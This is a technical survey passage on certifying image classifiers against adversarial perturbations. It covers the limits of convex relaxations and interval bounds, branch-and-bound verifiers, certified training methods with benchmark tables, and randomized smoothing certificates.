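With two inputs, no finite ReLU network computes even max(x, y) in a way that makes the triangle relaxation precise. Consider the network y + max(0, x − y), with both inputs between 0 and 1. The top edge of the triangle allows the ReLU to output (x − y + 1)/2, so at x = y = 1 the relaxed output can reach 1.5, although the true maximum is 1. The proof extends this to all networks by restricting the inputs to a small enough box around a point where x = y. In that box, every unit either keeps its state or switches exactly where x =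 y, so the network reduces to y + max(0, x − y) without losing precision.

The theorem is a limited obstacle to certification because it requires exact bounds on every box. Baader and two co-authors had already proved in 2020 that, for any continuous function on a bounded region and any chosen error, some ReLU network approximates the function with interval bounds that are off by no more than that error. A certificate needs only a positive lower bound, so a small error does no harm when the margin is large enough. Neither theorem shows whether training can find such networks, and in practice training with the looser interval bounds has often produced better networks than training with the triangle relaxation.

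An obvious way past the barrier is to relax several units together, which works for max(x, y). Adding the constraint that x − y can't be large when y is large bounds the ReLU's output by 1 − y, so the total is at most 1. But Mao, Zhang and Vechev (2024), in *Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification*, prove that joint relaxations also have a barrier. Their first theorem applies even to the strongest possible method that works one layer at a time, which computes the smallest convex set around everything each layer can do. For any input region bounded by flat faces and any number T, there is a ReLU network on which this method's lower bound is too low by at least T.

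In their example, the first layer maps a square of inputs to pairs of values (u₁, u₂). The pairs (2, 0) and (0, 2) can occur, but their midpoint (1, 1) cannot. Any convex set that contains the first two must also contain (1, 1). The rest of the network computes |u₁ − 1| + |u₂ − 1|. Its true minimum is 1, but its value at (1, 1) is 0, so the relaxation can't prove a lower bound above 0. Multiplying the output weights by T makes the error as large as T, but this alone doesn't affect certification because it multiplies the true margin by T as well. If we instead subtract 0.5 from the original output, certification fails because the true margin is always at least 0.5 but the relaxation can't rule out −0.5.

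A second theorem covers methods that treat several consecutive layers together. If a method treats at most a fixed fraction of the network's layers at once, and that fraction is below 1, its error is again at least T on some network. The proof inserts layers that copy their input between the two halves of the earlier example, enough of them that the method cannot treat both halves together. Both theorems use networks constructed to make the relaxation's error large, so they don't provide an estimate of the error on a trained network.

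Mao and colleagues also prove that for any ReLU network and any input region with flat faces, there is an equivalent network for which the strongest one-layer method gives exact bounds. However, the construction adds layers that clip the output to its true range, so one has to know that range before building the network. They checked all their proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer verifies each step.

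### Splitting and bounding together

Exact verifiers avoid the barrier through branch and bound, which splits the problem whenever a relaxation is too loose. The verifier first computes a quick lower bound on the lead. If the bound is positive, the input is certified. Otherwise, the verifier picks an unstable ReLU and creates two subproblems, one with the unit active and one with it inactive. It then bounds each subproblem, discards those with a positive bound and splits the rest. For y + max(0, x − y) with both inputs between 0 and 1, one split lowers the upper bound from 1.5 to the exact value of 1, because the output is x when the unit is active and y when it is inactive.

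The mixed-integer solver works in a similar way but solves a linear program for each subproblem. Newer verifiers use linear bounds like CROWN's, which are looser but take so little computation that a graphics processor can compute them for many subproblems in parallel. The best-known example is α,β-CROWN, named after two sets of numbers that it adjusts for each problem.

The α values are the slopes of the lower lines. Any slope between 0 and 1 gives a valid bound, so the verifier can improve the slopes by gradient steps and stop at any time.

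The β values incorporate the split condition into the bound. If a subproblem has the condition z ≤ 0, then βz ≤ 0 for any β ≥ 0, so a lower bound on lead + βz is also a lower bound on the lead. For example, if the lead is 1 − x, with x between 0 and 2, and the condition is x − 0.5 ≤ 0, ignoring the condition gives a bound of −1. With β = 1, the expression becomes 1 − x + (x − 0.5) = 0.5, which is the exact minimum under the condition.

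Mao and colleagues describe branch and bound as the most effective exact method at present. It must split on more units as the network grows or the radius increases, and in the worst case the number of subproblems doubles with each unstable unit. Mao and colleagues prove that branch and bound never needs more subproblems with the strongest one-layer joint relaxation than with a single-unit relaxation, if the verifier closes a subproblem only when its bounds are guaranteed to be exact. In one constructed example, it needs exponentially fewer with the joint relaxation. But each joint bound takes far more computation, so having fewer subproblems does not necessarily save time on an ordinary network. Mao and colleagues write that all existing branch-and-bound methods use single-unit relaxations, but a 2022 paper by Ferrari and colleagues, which they cite, had already combined branch and bound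 with joint relaxations.

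## Training and certifying with interval bounds

Branch and bound can take many minutes to certify one image. Interval bound propagation (IBP) needs about as much computation as two ordinary passes through the network, because it carries only a lower and an upper limit for each unit from layer to layer. These limits are usually too wide to certify anything on a network trained in the standard way. They became useful when researchers used them to compute the training loss, and most of the best ReLU networks with ℓ∞ certificates are now trained this way.

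### The rules for each layer

For an ℓ∞ ball of radius ε, each input value x_i starts with the limits x_i − ε and x_i + ε. Let μ be the list of midpoints between the limits and r the list of half-widths. A layer that computes Wz + b turns them into

μ′ = Wμ + b and r′ = |W| r,

where |W| contains the absolute values of the weights. An output is largest when every input value sits at whichever end of its range raises that output, so the contributions to the half-width never cancel. With weights (3, −4) and half-widths of 0.1, for example, the output has a half-width of 0.7. A ReLU never falls when its input rises, so it turns the limits l and u into max(0, l) and max(0, u).

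Both rules are exact for a single unit. The error comes from combining units, because the bounds allow every combination of values within them, including combinations that no input produces.

Gowal, Dvijotham and colleagues (2018), in *On the Effectiveness of Interval Bound Propagation for Training Verifiably Robust Models*, remove part of this error at the output. Instead of bounding two scores and subtracting the limits, they subtract the two classes' output weights first and bound the lead directly, so anything the scores share cancels. Let m_j be the resulting lower limit on the lead of the correct class over class j. If every m_j is positive, the input is certified. For training, the limits replace the actual leads in the cross-entropy, as Wong and Kolter's bounds do in their method:

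worst-case loss = ln(1 + Σ_j e^(−m_j)).

### The example network

At x = 1 with a radius ε of at most 0.5, the first unit of g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5) has limits 1 − ε and 1 + ε, and the second has limits 0.5 − ε and 0.5 + ε. The lower limit of the margin is the smallest first value minus the largest second value:

(1 − ε) − (0.5 + ε) = 0.5 − 2ε.

This bound reaches zero at ε = 0.25, so intervals certify a radius of only 0.25, although the true radius is 1. The calculation uses x = 1 − ε in the first unit and x = 1 + ε in the second, but a single input cannot have both values. The triangle relaxation preserves the units' dependence on the same input and certifies every radius below 1.

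The same function can be written as 0.5 − max(0, 0.5 − max(0, x)), which suits intervals much better because x appears only once, so the bound cannot combine different values of x from different units. For ε between 0.5 and 1, the inner ReLU has limits 1 − ε and 1 + ε, the outer one has limits 0 and ε − 0.5, and the lower limit of g is 1 − ε. Intervals now certify every radius below 1. How loose the bound is therefore depends on the weights as well as on the function, and training can change the weights.

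### Making a loose bound useful

Gowal and colleagues were not the first to train on interval bounds, but they found that doing so directly was unstable. They introduced the bound gradually with the loss

κ · ordinary loss + (1 − κ) · worst-case loss.

The weight κ starts at 1 and falls to 1/2. The radius starts at 0, where the two losses are equal, and rises slowly to its target. Tests showed that the radius schedule was necessary. A target larger than the test radius often gave better results, and the best MNIST networks in these tests for a radius of 0.3 were trained with a target of 0.4.

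The table gives the error rates of their networks. The last two columns compare the certified error from interval bounds alone with that from the mixed-integer search of Tjeng and colleagues, which switched to a linear program after ten minutes.

| Dataset and radius | Clean error | Error under attack | Certified error, intervals | Certified error, search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 0.1 | 1.06% | 2.11% | 2.92% | 2.23% |
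| MNIST, 0.3 | 1.66% | 6.12% | 8.21% | 8.05% |
| CIFAR-10, 2/255 | 29.84% | 45.09% | 55.88% | 49.98% |
| CIFAR-10, 8/255 | 50.51% | 65.23% | 68.44% | 67.96% |

These were large improvements in 2018, except at 2/255. Gowal and colleagues list earlier certified errors of 3.67% and 19.32% for the two MNIST radii and 78.22% for CIFAR-10 at 8/255. At 2/255, an earlier extension of Wong and Kolter's method did better, with 46.11%. Three of the four interval figures are within 0.7 points of the search result, so training had adapted the networks to the bound. At 2/255 the difference was almost six points, and a user who relied on intervals alone would have failed to certify many safe images.

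The method was also fast. On a small MNIST network, one pass through the training data took 3.5 seconds, compared with 1.5 seconds for ordinary training, 8.5 seconds for adversarial training and two minutes for the extended Wong and Kolter method. This speed made it possible to train a network on ImageNet photographs reduced to 64 × 64 pixels. The network had certified predictions for 6% of images at a radius of 1/255, but its clean accuracy was only 16%, compared with 51% for the same design with ordinary training.

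### Why tighter relaxations often train worse networks

A tighter relaxation certifies more images on any given network. In *On the Paradox of Certified Training*, Jovanović, Balunović and colleagues (2021) tested whether it is also better for training by training the same networks with five relaxations. They measured tightness on an ordinary MNIST network, as the area under the curve of certified accuracy against radius. In the table, hBox uses intervals only for unstable ReLUs and treats the other steps exactly, while CROWN-IBP uses intervals for the hidden layers and CROWN for the output. The last two columns give the certified accuracy of convolutional networks trained with each relaxation.

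| Relaxation | Tightness | Continuous | Low sensitivity | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Intervals | 0.73 | yes | yes | 86.8% | 29.0% |
| hBox | 1.76 | no | yes | 83.7% | 20.0% |
| CROWN-IBP | 2.15 | no | no | 75.4% | 24.3% |
| Fast-Lin | 3.00 | yes | no | 69.8% | 22.8% |
| CROWN | 3.36 | no | no | 70.2% | out of memory |

Interval bounds, the loosest relaxation, produced the best network on both datasets. The only exception across all the experiments was a Fashion-MNIST network on which CROWN-IBP certified 41.1% and intervals 40.4%.

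hBox is provably tighter than intervals on every network, so on the best interval-trained network it certifies at least as many images as intervals do. Good weights for hBox therefore exist, but gradient training fails to find them. Jovanović and colleagues attribute this failure to the two properties in the middle columns.

The first is continuity, which CROWN's bounds lack. CROWN bounds an unstable ReLU between two lines and gives the lower one a slope of 0 or 1, whichever leaves the smaller area between them. An example is the unit max(0, x + w) + 1, where x lies between −1 and 1 and w is a trainable weight. For w slightly below 0, CROWN chooses slope 0 and gets a lower bound of 1, which is exact. For w slightly above 0, it chooses slope 1, and the bound drops to just above 0, although the true minimum is still 1. The gradient on one side of such a jump gives no information about the other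 side. A large network has many of these jumps, and a training step can cross one and land in a region from which later steps do not recover.

Sensitivity, the second property, describes how complicated the bound is as a function of the weights. If the first layer's weights shift by δ along the gradient, the interval bounds are piecewise linear in δ. Fast-Lin and CROWN multiply by u/(u − l) at every unstable unit, which puts δ in both the numerator and the denominator. The next layer adds many of these fractions, and putting them over a common denominator multiplies the degree of the polynomials. With two ReLU layers of 100 units each, the degree can reach 60,000 in the worst case. High-degree functions can have many local optima where training gets stuck.

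The table supports this account but does not prove it, because the relaxations differ in several ways at once. In a more controlled experiment, Jovanović and colleagues deliberately widened the intervals. One version added a fixed amount to both ends of every interval before each ReLU, which keeps the bound continuous. Other versions added a smaller amount that jumped as the interval's limits changed. In one setting, the continuous version certified 80.0% of MNIST images. A version with few jumps certified 81.8%, which suggests that its tighter bounds outweighed the jumps. With very many jumps, the average fell to 57.0%, although the bounds were still tighter than in the continuous version. They also tried to repair the existing relaxations, but improving one property usually harmed another, and no repaired version did better than intervals.

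### Smoothing the loss

Smoothing the loss should help the tighter relaxations if jumps and local optima are the obstacle. In *Gaussian Loss Smoothing Enables Certified Training with Tight Convex Relaxations*, Balauca, Müller and colleagues (2024) replace the loss at the current weights with its average over random Gaussian changes to those weights. They prove that the averaged loss is continuous and infinitely differentiable, as long as the original loss does not grow too fast. In the example with the weight w, averaging turns the jump at 0 into a slope that a gradient step can follow.

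The average has to be estimated from samples. One version uses only loss values, and a faster one, RGS, uses gradients at the sampled weights. With ordinary gradients, certified accuracy was 91.23% for training on intervals and 90.04% for training on CROWN's relaxation. With RGS, it fell slightly to 90.46% for intervals and rose to 91.88% for CROWN's relaxation. CROWN's relaxation therefore overtook intervals, as the explanation predicts, although the best result improved by less than a percentage point.

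The amount of smoothing must be chosen carefully. On one network, Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.000001 left a bad local minimum in place, 0.00005 removed it, and 0.0005 made the loss almost flat. On deep networks, CROWN's relaxation also takes much more computation than interval bounds. Kaulen, Shavit and Hoos (2026) point out in *Rethinking Evaluation Paradigms in IBP-based Certified Training* that the leading methods still train on interval bounds.

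### How training tightens the intervals, and at what price

Smoothness explains why interval training works as an optimisation, but the trained network is useful only because its intervals are tight. Melis, Martínez Del Rincón and Sharma (2026), in *Improving Certified Robustness via Adversarial Distillation*, credit Yuhao Mao, Müller, Fischer and Vechev (2024) with showing that training with interval bounds brings a network's interval limits closer to the true range of its outputs, while training without them does not.

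If all the units between two layers with weights W₁ and W₂ stay active, the network is linear and the true half-width of its output is |W₂W₁| r. Interval bounds give |W₂||W₁| r. The two agree only if the paths from an input value to an output all have the same sign. In the first form of the example network, one path has weight 1 and the other −1, so the true half-width is 0 and the interval half-width is 2ε. Training on the worst-case loss penalizes this kind of cancellation, so the network learns to avoid it.

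Cancellation also lets a network represent complicated functions. Balauca and colleagues write that interval training severely restricts what the network can learn, which lowers its clean accuracy. Newer methods loosen this restriction by giving the interval bound less weight.

### Mixing an attack with interval bounds

The loss on an attacked image is a lower bound on the worst-case loss, and the interval loss is an upper bound. MTL-IBP, which De Palma and five co-authors introduced in 2024, takes a weighted average of the two:

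loss = (1 − α) · loss on the attacked image + α · interval loss.

The training loss weights the attack loss by 1 − α and the interval loss by α, so α = 0 gives adversarial training and α = 1 gives pure interval training. Because the interval loss can be very large, a small α is often enough for it to contribute substantially to the total. With an attack loss of 0.5, an interval loss of 40 and α = 0.01, the total is 0.895, of which the interval term contributes 0.4.

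The average can be lower than the true worst-case loss, so a low training loss does not certify robustness. A separate verifier, usually α,β-CROWN or another branch-and-bound program, provides the certificate after training. Training only has to produce a network that such a verifier can certify, which is a weaker requirement than tight intervals.

De Palma (2026), in *Learning Better Certified Models from Empirically-Robust Teachers*, uses the term "expressive" for losses that move continuously from the attack loss to the interval loss as α rises from 0 to 1. Several other methods combine attacks and intervals in different ways:

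- SABR runs an attack and then propagates a small box around the point it finds. If the box has a tenth of the full radius, the intervals start out ten times narrower.
- TAPS divides the network in two, using intervals for the first part and an attack for the second. STAPS does the same with a small box like SABR's.
- CC-IBP averages the leads instead of the losses. It combines each lead on the attacked image with its interval lower limit and puts the result into the cross-entropy.
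- CC-DIST adds a teacher to CC-IBP, namely a network of the same design that has already undergone adversarial training. A penalty keeps the values entering the student's last layer close to the teacher's, and these values too are a mixture of attacked values and interval limits.

AD-CERT, the method of Melis and colleagues, also uses an adversarially trained teacher but compares only the output probabilities. Its loss is

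(1 − α) · KL(teacher on the original image ‖ student on the attacked image) + α · interval loss.

The KL divergence measures how far the student's class probabilities are from the teacher's and is zero when they agree, so the student has a finite target. If the teacher assigns 90% to one class and 9% to another, the KL term is lowest when the student's logit for the first class exceeds its logit for the second by ln 10, or about 2.3. Ordinary adversarial training has no finite target, because a larger logit gap in favor of the correct class always lowers the loss.

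Melis and colleagues suggest that the finite target makes training smoother. They did not test smoothness directly, but they varied the teacher on CIFAR-10 at 8/255. AD-CERT certified 35.9% of images, compared with 35.4% when the teacher had only ordinary training and 35.0% when the teacher also saw the attacked image. With an ordinarily trained teacher, AD-CERT only matched MTL-IBP, which certified 35.4% in CTBench without a teacher, so its small gain seems to depend on the teacher being robust.

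### The 2026 benchmark

The next table shows the results that Melis and colleagues collected for these methods. Each cell gives clean accuracy followed by certified accuracy. TinyImageNet is a reduced version of ImageNet with 64 × 64 images. Most of the figures for older methods come from CTBench, a 2025 benchmark that reimplemented and retuned them in one library.

| Method | MNIST, 0.1 | MNIST, 0.3 | CIFAR-10, 2/255 | CIFAR-10, 8/255 | TinyImageNet, 1/255 |
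|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| IBP | 98.9 / 98.3 | 98.5 / 93.8 | 67.5 / 56.0 | 48.5 / 35.3 | 26.8 / 19.8 |
| SABR | 99.1 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.7 | 77.9 / 63.6 | 52.7 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 21.0 |
| TAPS or STAPS | 99.2 / 98.5 | 98.6 / 94.0 | 77.1 / 64.2 | 50.0 / 35.3 | 30.6 / 22.3 |
| MTL-IBP | 99.2 / 98.4 | 98.7 / 93.9 | 78.8 / 64.4 | 54.3 / 35.4 | 36.0 / 27.7 |
| CC-DIST | not listed | not listed | 81.6 / 64.6 | 55.1 / 35.5 | 43.8 / 27.9 |
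| AD-CERT | 99.3 / 98.5 | 98.9 / 94.0 | 79.2 / 65.1 | 53.7 / 35.8 | 40.1 / 28.2 |
| SortNet | 99.0 / 98.1 | 98.5 / 93.4 | 67.7 / 56.9 | 54.8 / 40.4 | 25.7 / 18.2 |

AD-CERT has the highest certified accuracy of the ReLU networks in every column, though sometimes only in the second decimal place. SortNet beats it by 4.6 points on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 but is eight to ten points behind at the smaller radii on CIFAR-10 and TinyImageNet. Instead of ReLUs, SortNet uses functions that measure ℓ∞ distances, which give it a Lipschitz constant of 1 in that norm by design.

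Adding an attack to the loss helps much more at small radii. It raises certified accuracy on CIFAR-10 from 56.0% to as much as 65.1% at 2/255, but only from 35.3% to 35.8% at 8/255. Gowal and colleagues' 2018 network already certified 32.0% at 8/255.

Half-point leads among the newest methods are too small to show which is best. In a direct comparison that used the same teacher and AD-CERT's settings throughout, CC-DIST certified only 59.8% at 2/255, almost five points below its published figure. Melis and colleagues acknowledge that more tuning might close part of the gap. Over three runs at 8/255, AD-CERT averaged 35.8%, compared with 35.1% for MTL-IBP and 34.7% for CC-DIST.

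Kaulen and colleagues object to comparing methods by single configurations, because every method can trade clean accuracy for certified accuracy. They searched each method's settings automatically and kept those for which neither accuracy could rise without the other falling. On CIFAR-10 at 2/255, the retuned versions of SABR and MTL-IBP beat their earlier published results, including those from CTBench. AD-CERT's lead over these two methods at that radius is therefore measured against results that better tuning has already surpassed. Kaulen and colleagues also found that SABR tends to do better where clean accuracy is high and MTL-IBP where certified accuracy is high. They concluded that recent progress is smaller than the original papers suggest, especially at larger radii.

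Certifying these networks now takes more than two passes. Melis and colleagues first use an attack to search for a harmful change, then apply intervals, CROWN and finally branch and bound, with a limit of 1,000 seconds per image. On part of one A100 processor, training the CIFAR-10 network for 2/255 took about seven hours and certifying the test images took three days. At 8/255, where α was 0.5 instead of 0.01, certification took ten hours.

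### What intervals can and cannot prove

Mirman, Baader and Vechev (2021), in *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks*, prove that for some very simple data, no ReLU network allows interval proofs of robustness at every radius where a perfect classifier would be robust. Better training cannot overcome this limit, because the required network does not exist. Their dataset has three points on a line, with −2 and 2 in the negative class and 0 in the positive class. Neighboring points are 2 apart, so a perfect classifier would be robust at every radius below 1.

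An ordinary ReLU network can compute f(x) = 1 − max(0, x) − max(0, −x), which equals 1 − |x| and so is positive between −1 and 1 and negative outside. For inputs within ε of 0, interval bounds place each ReLU's output between 0 and ε. The lower bound on f is therefore 1 − 2ε, and the certified radius at 0 is only 0.5, half the true radius.

Other networks can do better, but interval bounds cannot certify any network at every radius below 1. A continuous function that is robust at all those radii must equal 0 at both −1 and 1, where the classes meet. Mirman and colleagues prove that if a ReLU network has the same output at two points, the interval bounds for some interval strictly between them include that output. Here, the bounds include 0 for some interval [a, b] with −1 < a and b < 1. A ball around 0 with a radius just below 1 contains [a, b], and a larger input interval never gives narrower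 bounds, so the ball's bounds also include 0 and the proof fails.

This is consistent with the theorem by Baader and two co-authors that, for any continuous function, some ReLU network approximates it with interval bounds as accurate as one likes. Suppose the radius to certify for the three points is 0.9. The minimum of 1 − |x| within that radius of 0 is 0.1. The theorem guarantees a network whose interval bounds are within 0.05 of the true values, and these bounds prove a margin of at least 0.05. The same argument works for a radius of 0.99 with a smaller error, but no single network's interval bounds can certify every radius below 1.

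Mirman and colleagues present their result as an explanation of the gap between certified and clean accuracy. It explains the gap at most partially, because practical certificates use a fixed radius, and the three-point theorem does not rule out success at any fixed radius below the limit.

Their second theorem applies at a fixed radius, but only to networks with one hidden layer. If points spaced 2 apart alternate between two classes, intervals cannot prove any such network robust at radius α for ⌈2/α⌉ + 5 or more points, which is nine points at a radius of 0.5. A network with one hidden layer can still classify any number of these points robustly, but intervals cannot prove that it does. Mirman and colleagues cite later work showing that two hidden layers are enough for the approximation theorem, which removes the obstacle.

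The three-point theorem also requires that each unit's output never decrease as its input rises. When x is within ε of 0, a unit that computes |x| directly has bounds 0 and ε, so the lower bound of 1 − |x| is 1 − ε, which is exact. In preliminary experiments, however, replacing ReLUs with such units did not make networks easier to train or certify.

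## Certifying by adding random noise

Lipschitz products, relaxations and interval bounds are all computed from a network's weights, and all become looser or slower as the network grows. Randomized smoothing needs only the network's decisions on noisy copies of the input, so it works with a classifier of any size and design. It derives its certificates from accuracy on noisy images, which is much easier to train for than resistance to attacks because random noise does far less harm than a worst-case change of the same length.

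### Certificates from differential privacy

*Certified Robustness to Adversarial Examples with Differential Privacy* (Lecuyer, Atlidakis and colleagues, 2018) used differential privacy, a standard for protecting personal data, to obtain the first certificates of this kind. An algorithm meets this standard if it adds enough randomness that changing one record in a database barely changes the probability of any result. Lecuyer and colleagues treated an image as the database and its pixels as the records. Their method, PixelDP, adds noise to the image or to an early layer, runs the network many times and averages the class scores.

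Suppose the noise meets the privacy standard with parameters β and γ for every change of length up to r. Let p_A be the average score of the winning class, on a scale from 0 to 1, and p_B that of the strongest rival. No change within r can push the winner's average below (p_A − γ)/e^β or raise a rival's above e^β p_B + γ. The decision is therefore safe if

p_A > e^(2β) p_B + (1 + e^β) γ.

For Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ in every pixel, the parameters satisfy σ = r √(2 ln(1.25/γ)) / β, with β at most 1. The user fixes σ and looks for the largest r that meets the condition.

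PixelDP produced the first certificates for full-size ImageNet photographs. Lecuyer and colleagues put a small noisy network, trained to reproduce its input, in front of the existing Inception-v3 classifier and briefly fine-tuned the combination, rather than retraining the large classifier from scratch. The combined model had a certified accuracy of 60% at an ℓ2 radius of 0.1 and a clean accuracy of 69%, compared with 77.5% for Inception-v3 alone.

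In *Certified Adversarial Robustness with Additive Noise*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2018) proved larger radii for the same kind of noise. They used the Rényi divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ. The divergence between the noisy copies of x and those of x + δ is α‖δ‖²/(2σ²), where α > 1 is an adjustable setting. Running a classifier on the copies cannot increase the divergence. The most probable class can change only if the divergence reaches a threshold that depends on the class probabilities, so any δ too short to reach the threshold is safe. Li and colleagues also trained the network to give similar outputs on an image and a noisy copy of it, which makes the winning class more probable and so increases the radius.

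### The theorem and its worst case

Both analyses certify less than the noise guarantees. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, found the exact limit of that guarantee. They start from any classifier, called the base classifier, and add Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to every input value. The smoothed classifier returns the class that the base classifier is most likely to choose for the noisy input, in effect taking a majority vote over infinitely many noisy copies.

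Let p_A now be the probability that the base classifier puts a noisy copy of x in the winning class, and p_B the probability of the runner-up. The theorem states that the vote stays the same for every change with an ℓ2 norm below

R = (σ/2) · (Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(p_B)).

The function Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below z, and Φ⁻¹ is its inverse. For example, Φ⁻¹(0.5) = 0 and Φ⁻¹(0.977) is about 2. With two classes, the formula simplifies to R = σΦ⁻¹(p_A).

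The proof for two classes considers a fixed change δ and asks which base classifier would make it most harmful. All we know is that the classifier puts noisy copies of x in class A with probability p_A. The worst classifier is the one that makes class A least likely for copies of x + δ. For any point z, the ratio of its probability density around x + δ to its density around x is

exp( ⟨δ, z − x⟩/σ² − ‖δ‖²/(2σ²) ),

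which grows as z moves in the direction of δ. The worst classifier has to give class A a total probability of p_A around x, and it does the most damage by choosing the points where this ratio is lowest. These points form a half-space, and its edge is perpendicular to δ at a distance of σΦ⁻¹(p_A) from x. The worst case is therefore a linear classifier. (The argument is a version of the Neyman–Pearson lemma from statistical testing.)

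Moving the input by δ brings it closer to this edge by ‖δ‖. The probability of class A is then

Φ( Φ⁻¹(p_A) − ‖δ‖/σ ),

and class A keeps its majority as long as ‖δ‖ is below σΦ⁻¹(p_A). With σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, the edge is at a distance of 1. After a change of length 0.6, class A still has a probability of at least Φ(0.8), or 0.79.

For the same noise and probabilities, the PixelDP analysis certifies a radius of about 0.27, the analysis by Li and colleagues certifies about 0.81, and the theorem certifies 1.

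No one can prove a larger radius from the class probabilities alone. For any change to the input longer than this radius, the linear classifier in the proof has the same probabilities at the original input, but its smoothed prediction changes. A particular smoothed classifier may still be far more robust than its certificate. Suppose that the input is a single number, σ = 1, and the base classifier assigns inputs between −0.61 and 0.61 to class B and all others to class A. At x = 0, class A has a probability of 0.54, so the certified radius is only 0.1. Yet class A wins the vote at every input, because no interval of that width contains half of the noisy copies. Cohen and colleagues use this construction to show that the certified radius can be arbitrarily small even when the true one is unlimited.

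### A margin divided by a known Lipschitz constant

Applying Φ⁻¹ to the probability in the proof shows that a change δ can lower the transformed score Φ⁻¹(p_A) by at most ‖δ‖/σ, so this score has a Lipschitz constant of 1/σ. Cohen and colleagues credit two later papers from 2019 with the general form of this result, which also covers base classifiers that return scores between 0 and 1 instead of a single class.

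The certificate has the same form as Hein and Andriushchenko's Theorem 2.1, a margin divided by a Lipschitz constant. For two classes, the margin is Φ⁻¹(p_A) − Φ⁻¹(0.5), which equals Φ⁻¹(p_A), and dividing it by 1/σ gives the radius. For more classes, both the winner's and the rival's transformed scores can change, so the constant for their difference is 2/σ. Finding the constant was the hard part in 2017, but with smoothing the user sets it by choosing σ, and it is valid even if the base classifier has no gradient.

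The margin is now the hard part to determine, because p_A has no formula and the user has to estimate it. The transform also gives a larger radius than the untransformed probability would. That probability can change by up to about 0.4/σ per unit of distance. At σ = 0.5 and p_A = 0.977, dividing the excess over one half by this maximum rate would give a radius of only 0.6.

### From noisy copies to a certificate

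Cohen and colleagues certify an input in four steps:

1. Classify 100 noisy copies and take the most common class as the candidate.
2. Classify 100,000 new noisy copies and count how many fall in the candidate class.
3. From this count, compute a lower confidence limit p for the probability of the class. The chance that p is above the true probability is at most 0.001.
4. If p is above one half, return the class and the radius σΦ⁻¹(p). Otherwise, abstain.

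The second step needs new copies because reusing the first sample would overestimate the probability of a class that came out ahead by luck. The procedure uses 1 − p as the upper limit on the probability of every other class. This loses little because one runner-up usually gets almost all of the remaining probability.

The error probability of 0.001 applies to each certificate separately, so errors accumulate over a test set.

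In the example network g(x) = max(0, x) − max(0, x − 0.5), the decision is class A exactly when x is positive. At x = 1 with σ = 0.5, a noisy copy is positive unless the noise is more than two standard deviations below zero. The probability of class A is therefore 0.977 and the radius is 0.5 × 2 = 1, which is the true safe radius. A typical sampling run of 100,000 copies gives a lower limit of about 0.976 on this probability, which reduces the radius to about 0.99.

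Cohen and colleagues prove that smoothing leaves the decisions of any two-class linear classifier unchanged, and that their theorem then gives the exact distance from the input to the decision boundary. The result is exact because the classifier's decision depends only on which side of a single boundary the input lies.

Sampling also limits how large a radius can be. If all 100,000 copies fall in the same class, the lower limit is 0.001^(1/100,000), or about 0.99993, which gives a radius of about 3.8σ. Ten times as many copies would raise this maximum only to about 4.3σ.

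In *Treatment of Statistical Estimation Problems in Randomized Smoothing for Adversarial Robustness*, Voráček (2024) improved the statistics in two ways. The standard confidence limit is too cautious when the true probability is close to 1, because it can never exceed the value for a unanimous sample. Adding a random number to the calculation makes the chance of error exactly 0.001 and gives larger radii on average. He also replaced the fixed sample size with confidence limits that remain valid however often the user checks them, so a user who only needs a yes or no at a given radius can stop early. Ten noisy copies, instead of 100,000, may be enough to show that an input can't be certified at that radius.

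### The certificate belongs to the vote

A smoothing certificate applies to the vote over noisy copies, not to the base classifier on its own. Suppose we alter the example network so that it also assigns inputs between 1.04 and 1.06 to class B. At x = 1, a change of 0.04 now changes the network's own decision. But only about 1.6% of the noisy copies land in that interval, so the probability of class A falls from 0.977 to 0.961 and the vote still has a certified radius of 0.88. The certificate therefore provides no guarantee if the network is deployed without noise.

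The vote requires running the base classifier on many noisy copies of each input, but a prediction needs far fewer copies than a certificate. On ImageNet with σ = 0.25, Cohen and colleagues made a prediction from 100 copies in 0.15 seconds, while a certificate took 110 seconds. Their prediction method abstains when the leading class is not clearly ahead, which happened for 12% of images with 100 copies and 1% with 10,000.

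An attacker can exploit these abstentions without violating any certificate. The theorem guarantees that the correct class keeps more than half of the vote within the radius, but near the edge it may keep only slightly more. The classifier will then often abstain when it predicts from a limited sample. Cohen and colleagues suggest a stricter certificate that guarantees a larger lead but has a smaller radius.

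### The ImageNet results of 2019

The theorem holds however the base classifier is trained, but the radius is useful only if the classifier recognises noisy images. Cohen and colleagues added Gaussian noise to the training images, as Lecuyer and colleagues had done. Certified accuracy fell when the noise level in training differed from the level used for the vote, and too little training noise seemed to do more harm than too much.

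The table shows their results for 500 ImageNet photographs. For scale, an ℓ2 change of 1 is enough to alter 100 pixel values by 25 out of 255 each, or 1,000 values by 8 each.

| Noise σ | Clean accuracy | Certified at 0.5 | Certified at 1 | Certified at 1.5 | Certified at 2 | Certified at 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 67% | 49% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| 0.50 | 57% | 46% | 37% | 29% | 0% | 0% |
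| 1.00 | 44% | 38% | 33% | 26% | 19% | 12% |

At the time, no other kind of certified defence had worked on full-size ImageNet photographs. On CIFAR-10, smoothing beat the extended version of Wong and Kolter's method at all but the smallest radii when both used the same small residual network. With a 110-layer base classifier, smoothing was ahead at every radius. Cohen and colleagues attribute the advantage to the fact that smoothing does not need a base classifier whose outputs are easy to bound.

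The table also shows why no single noise level suits every radius. With σ = 0.25, the ceiling of 3.8σ is 0.95, so the certified accuracy at radius 1 is zero however good the classifier is. More noise raises the ceiling but hides details of the image. Going from σ = 0.25 to σ = 1 lowers clean accuracy by 23 points.

### Better base classifiers

Later researchers kept the theorem and looked for base classifiers that make fewer mistakes on noisy images. In 2019, Hadi Salman and co-authors applied adversarial training, using attacks on the smoothed classifier instead of the base classifier alone.

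In 2022, Nicholas Carlini and five co-authors avoided training on noisy images. They passed each noisy copy through a diffusion model, an image generator that learns to remove Gaussian noise, and then through an ordinary classifier. The theorem applies unchanged because the denoiser and the classifier together count as the base classifier. They could therefore build a certified classifier entirely from existing networks.

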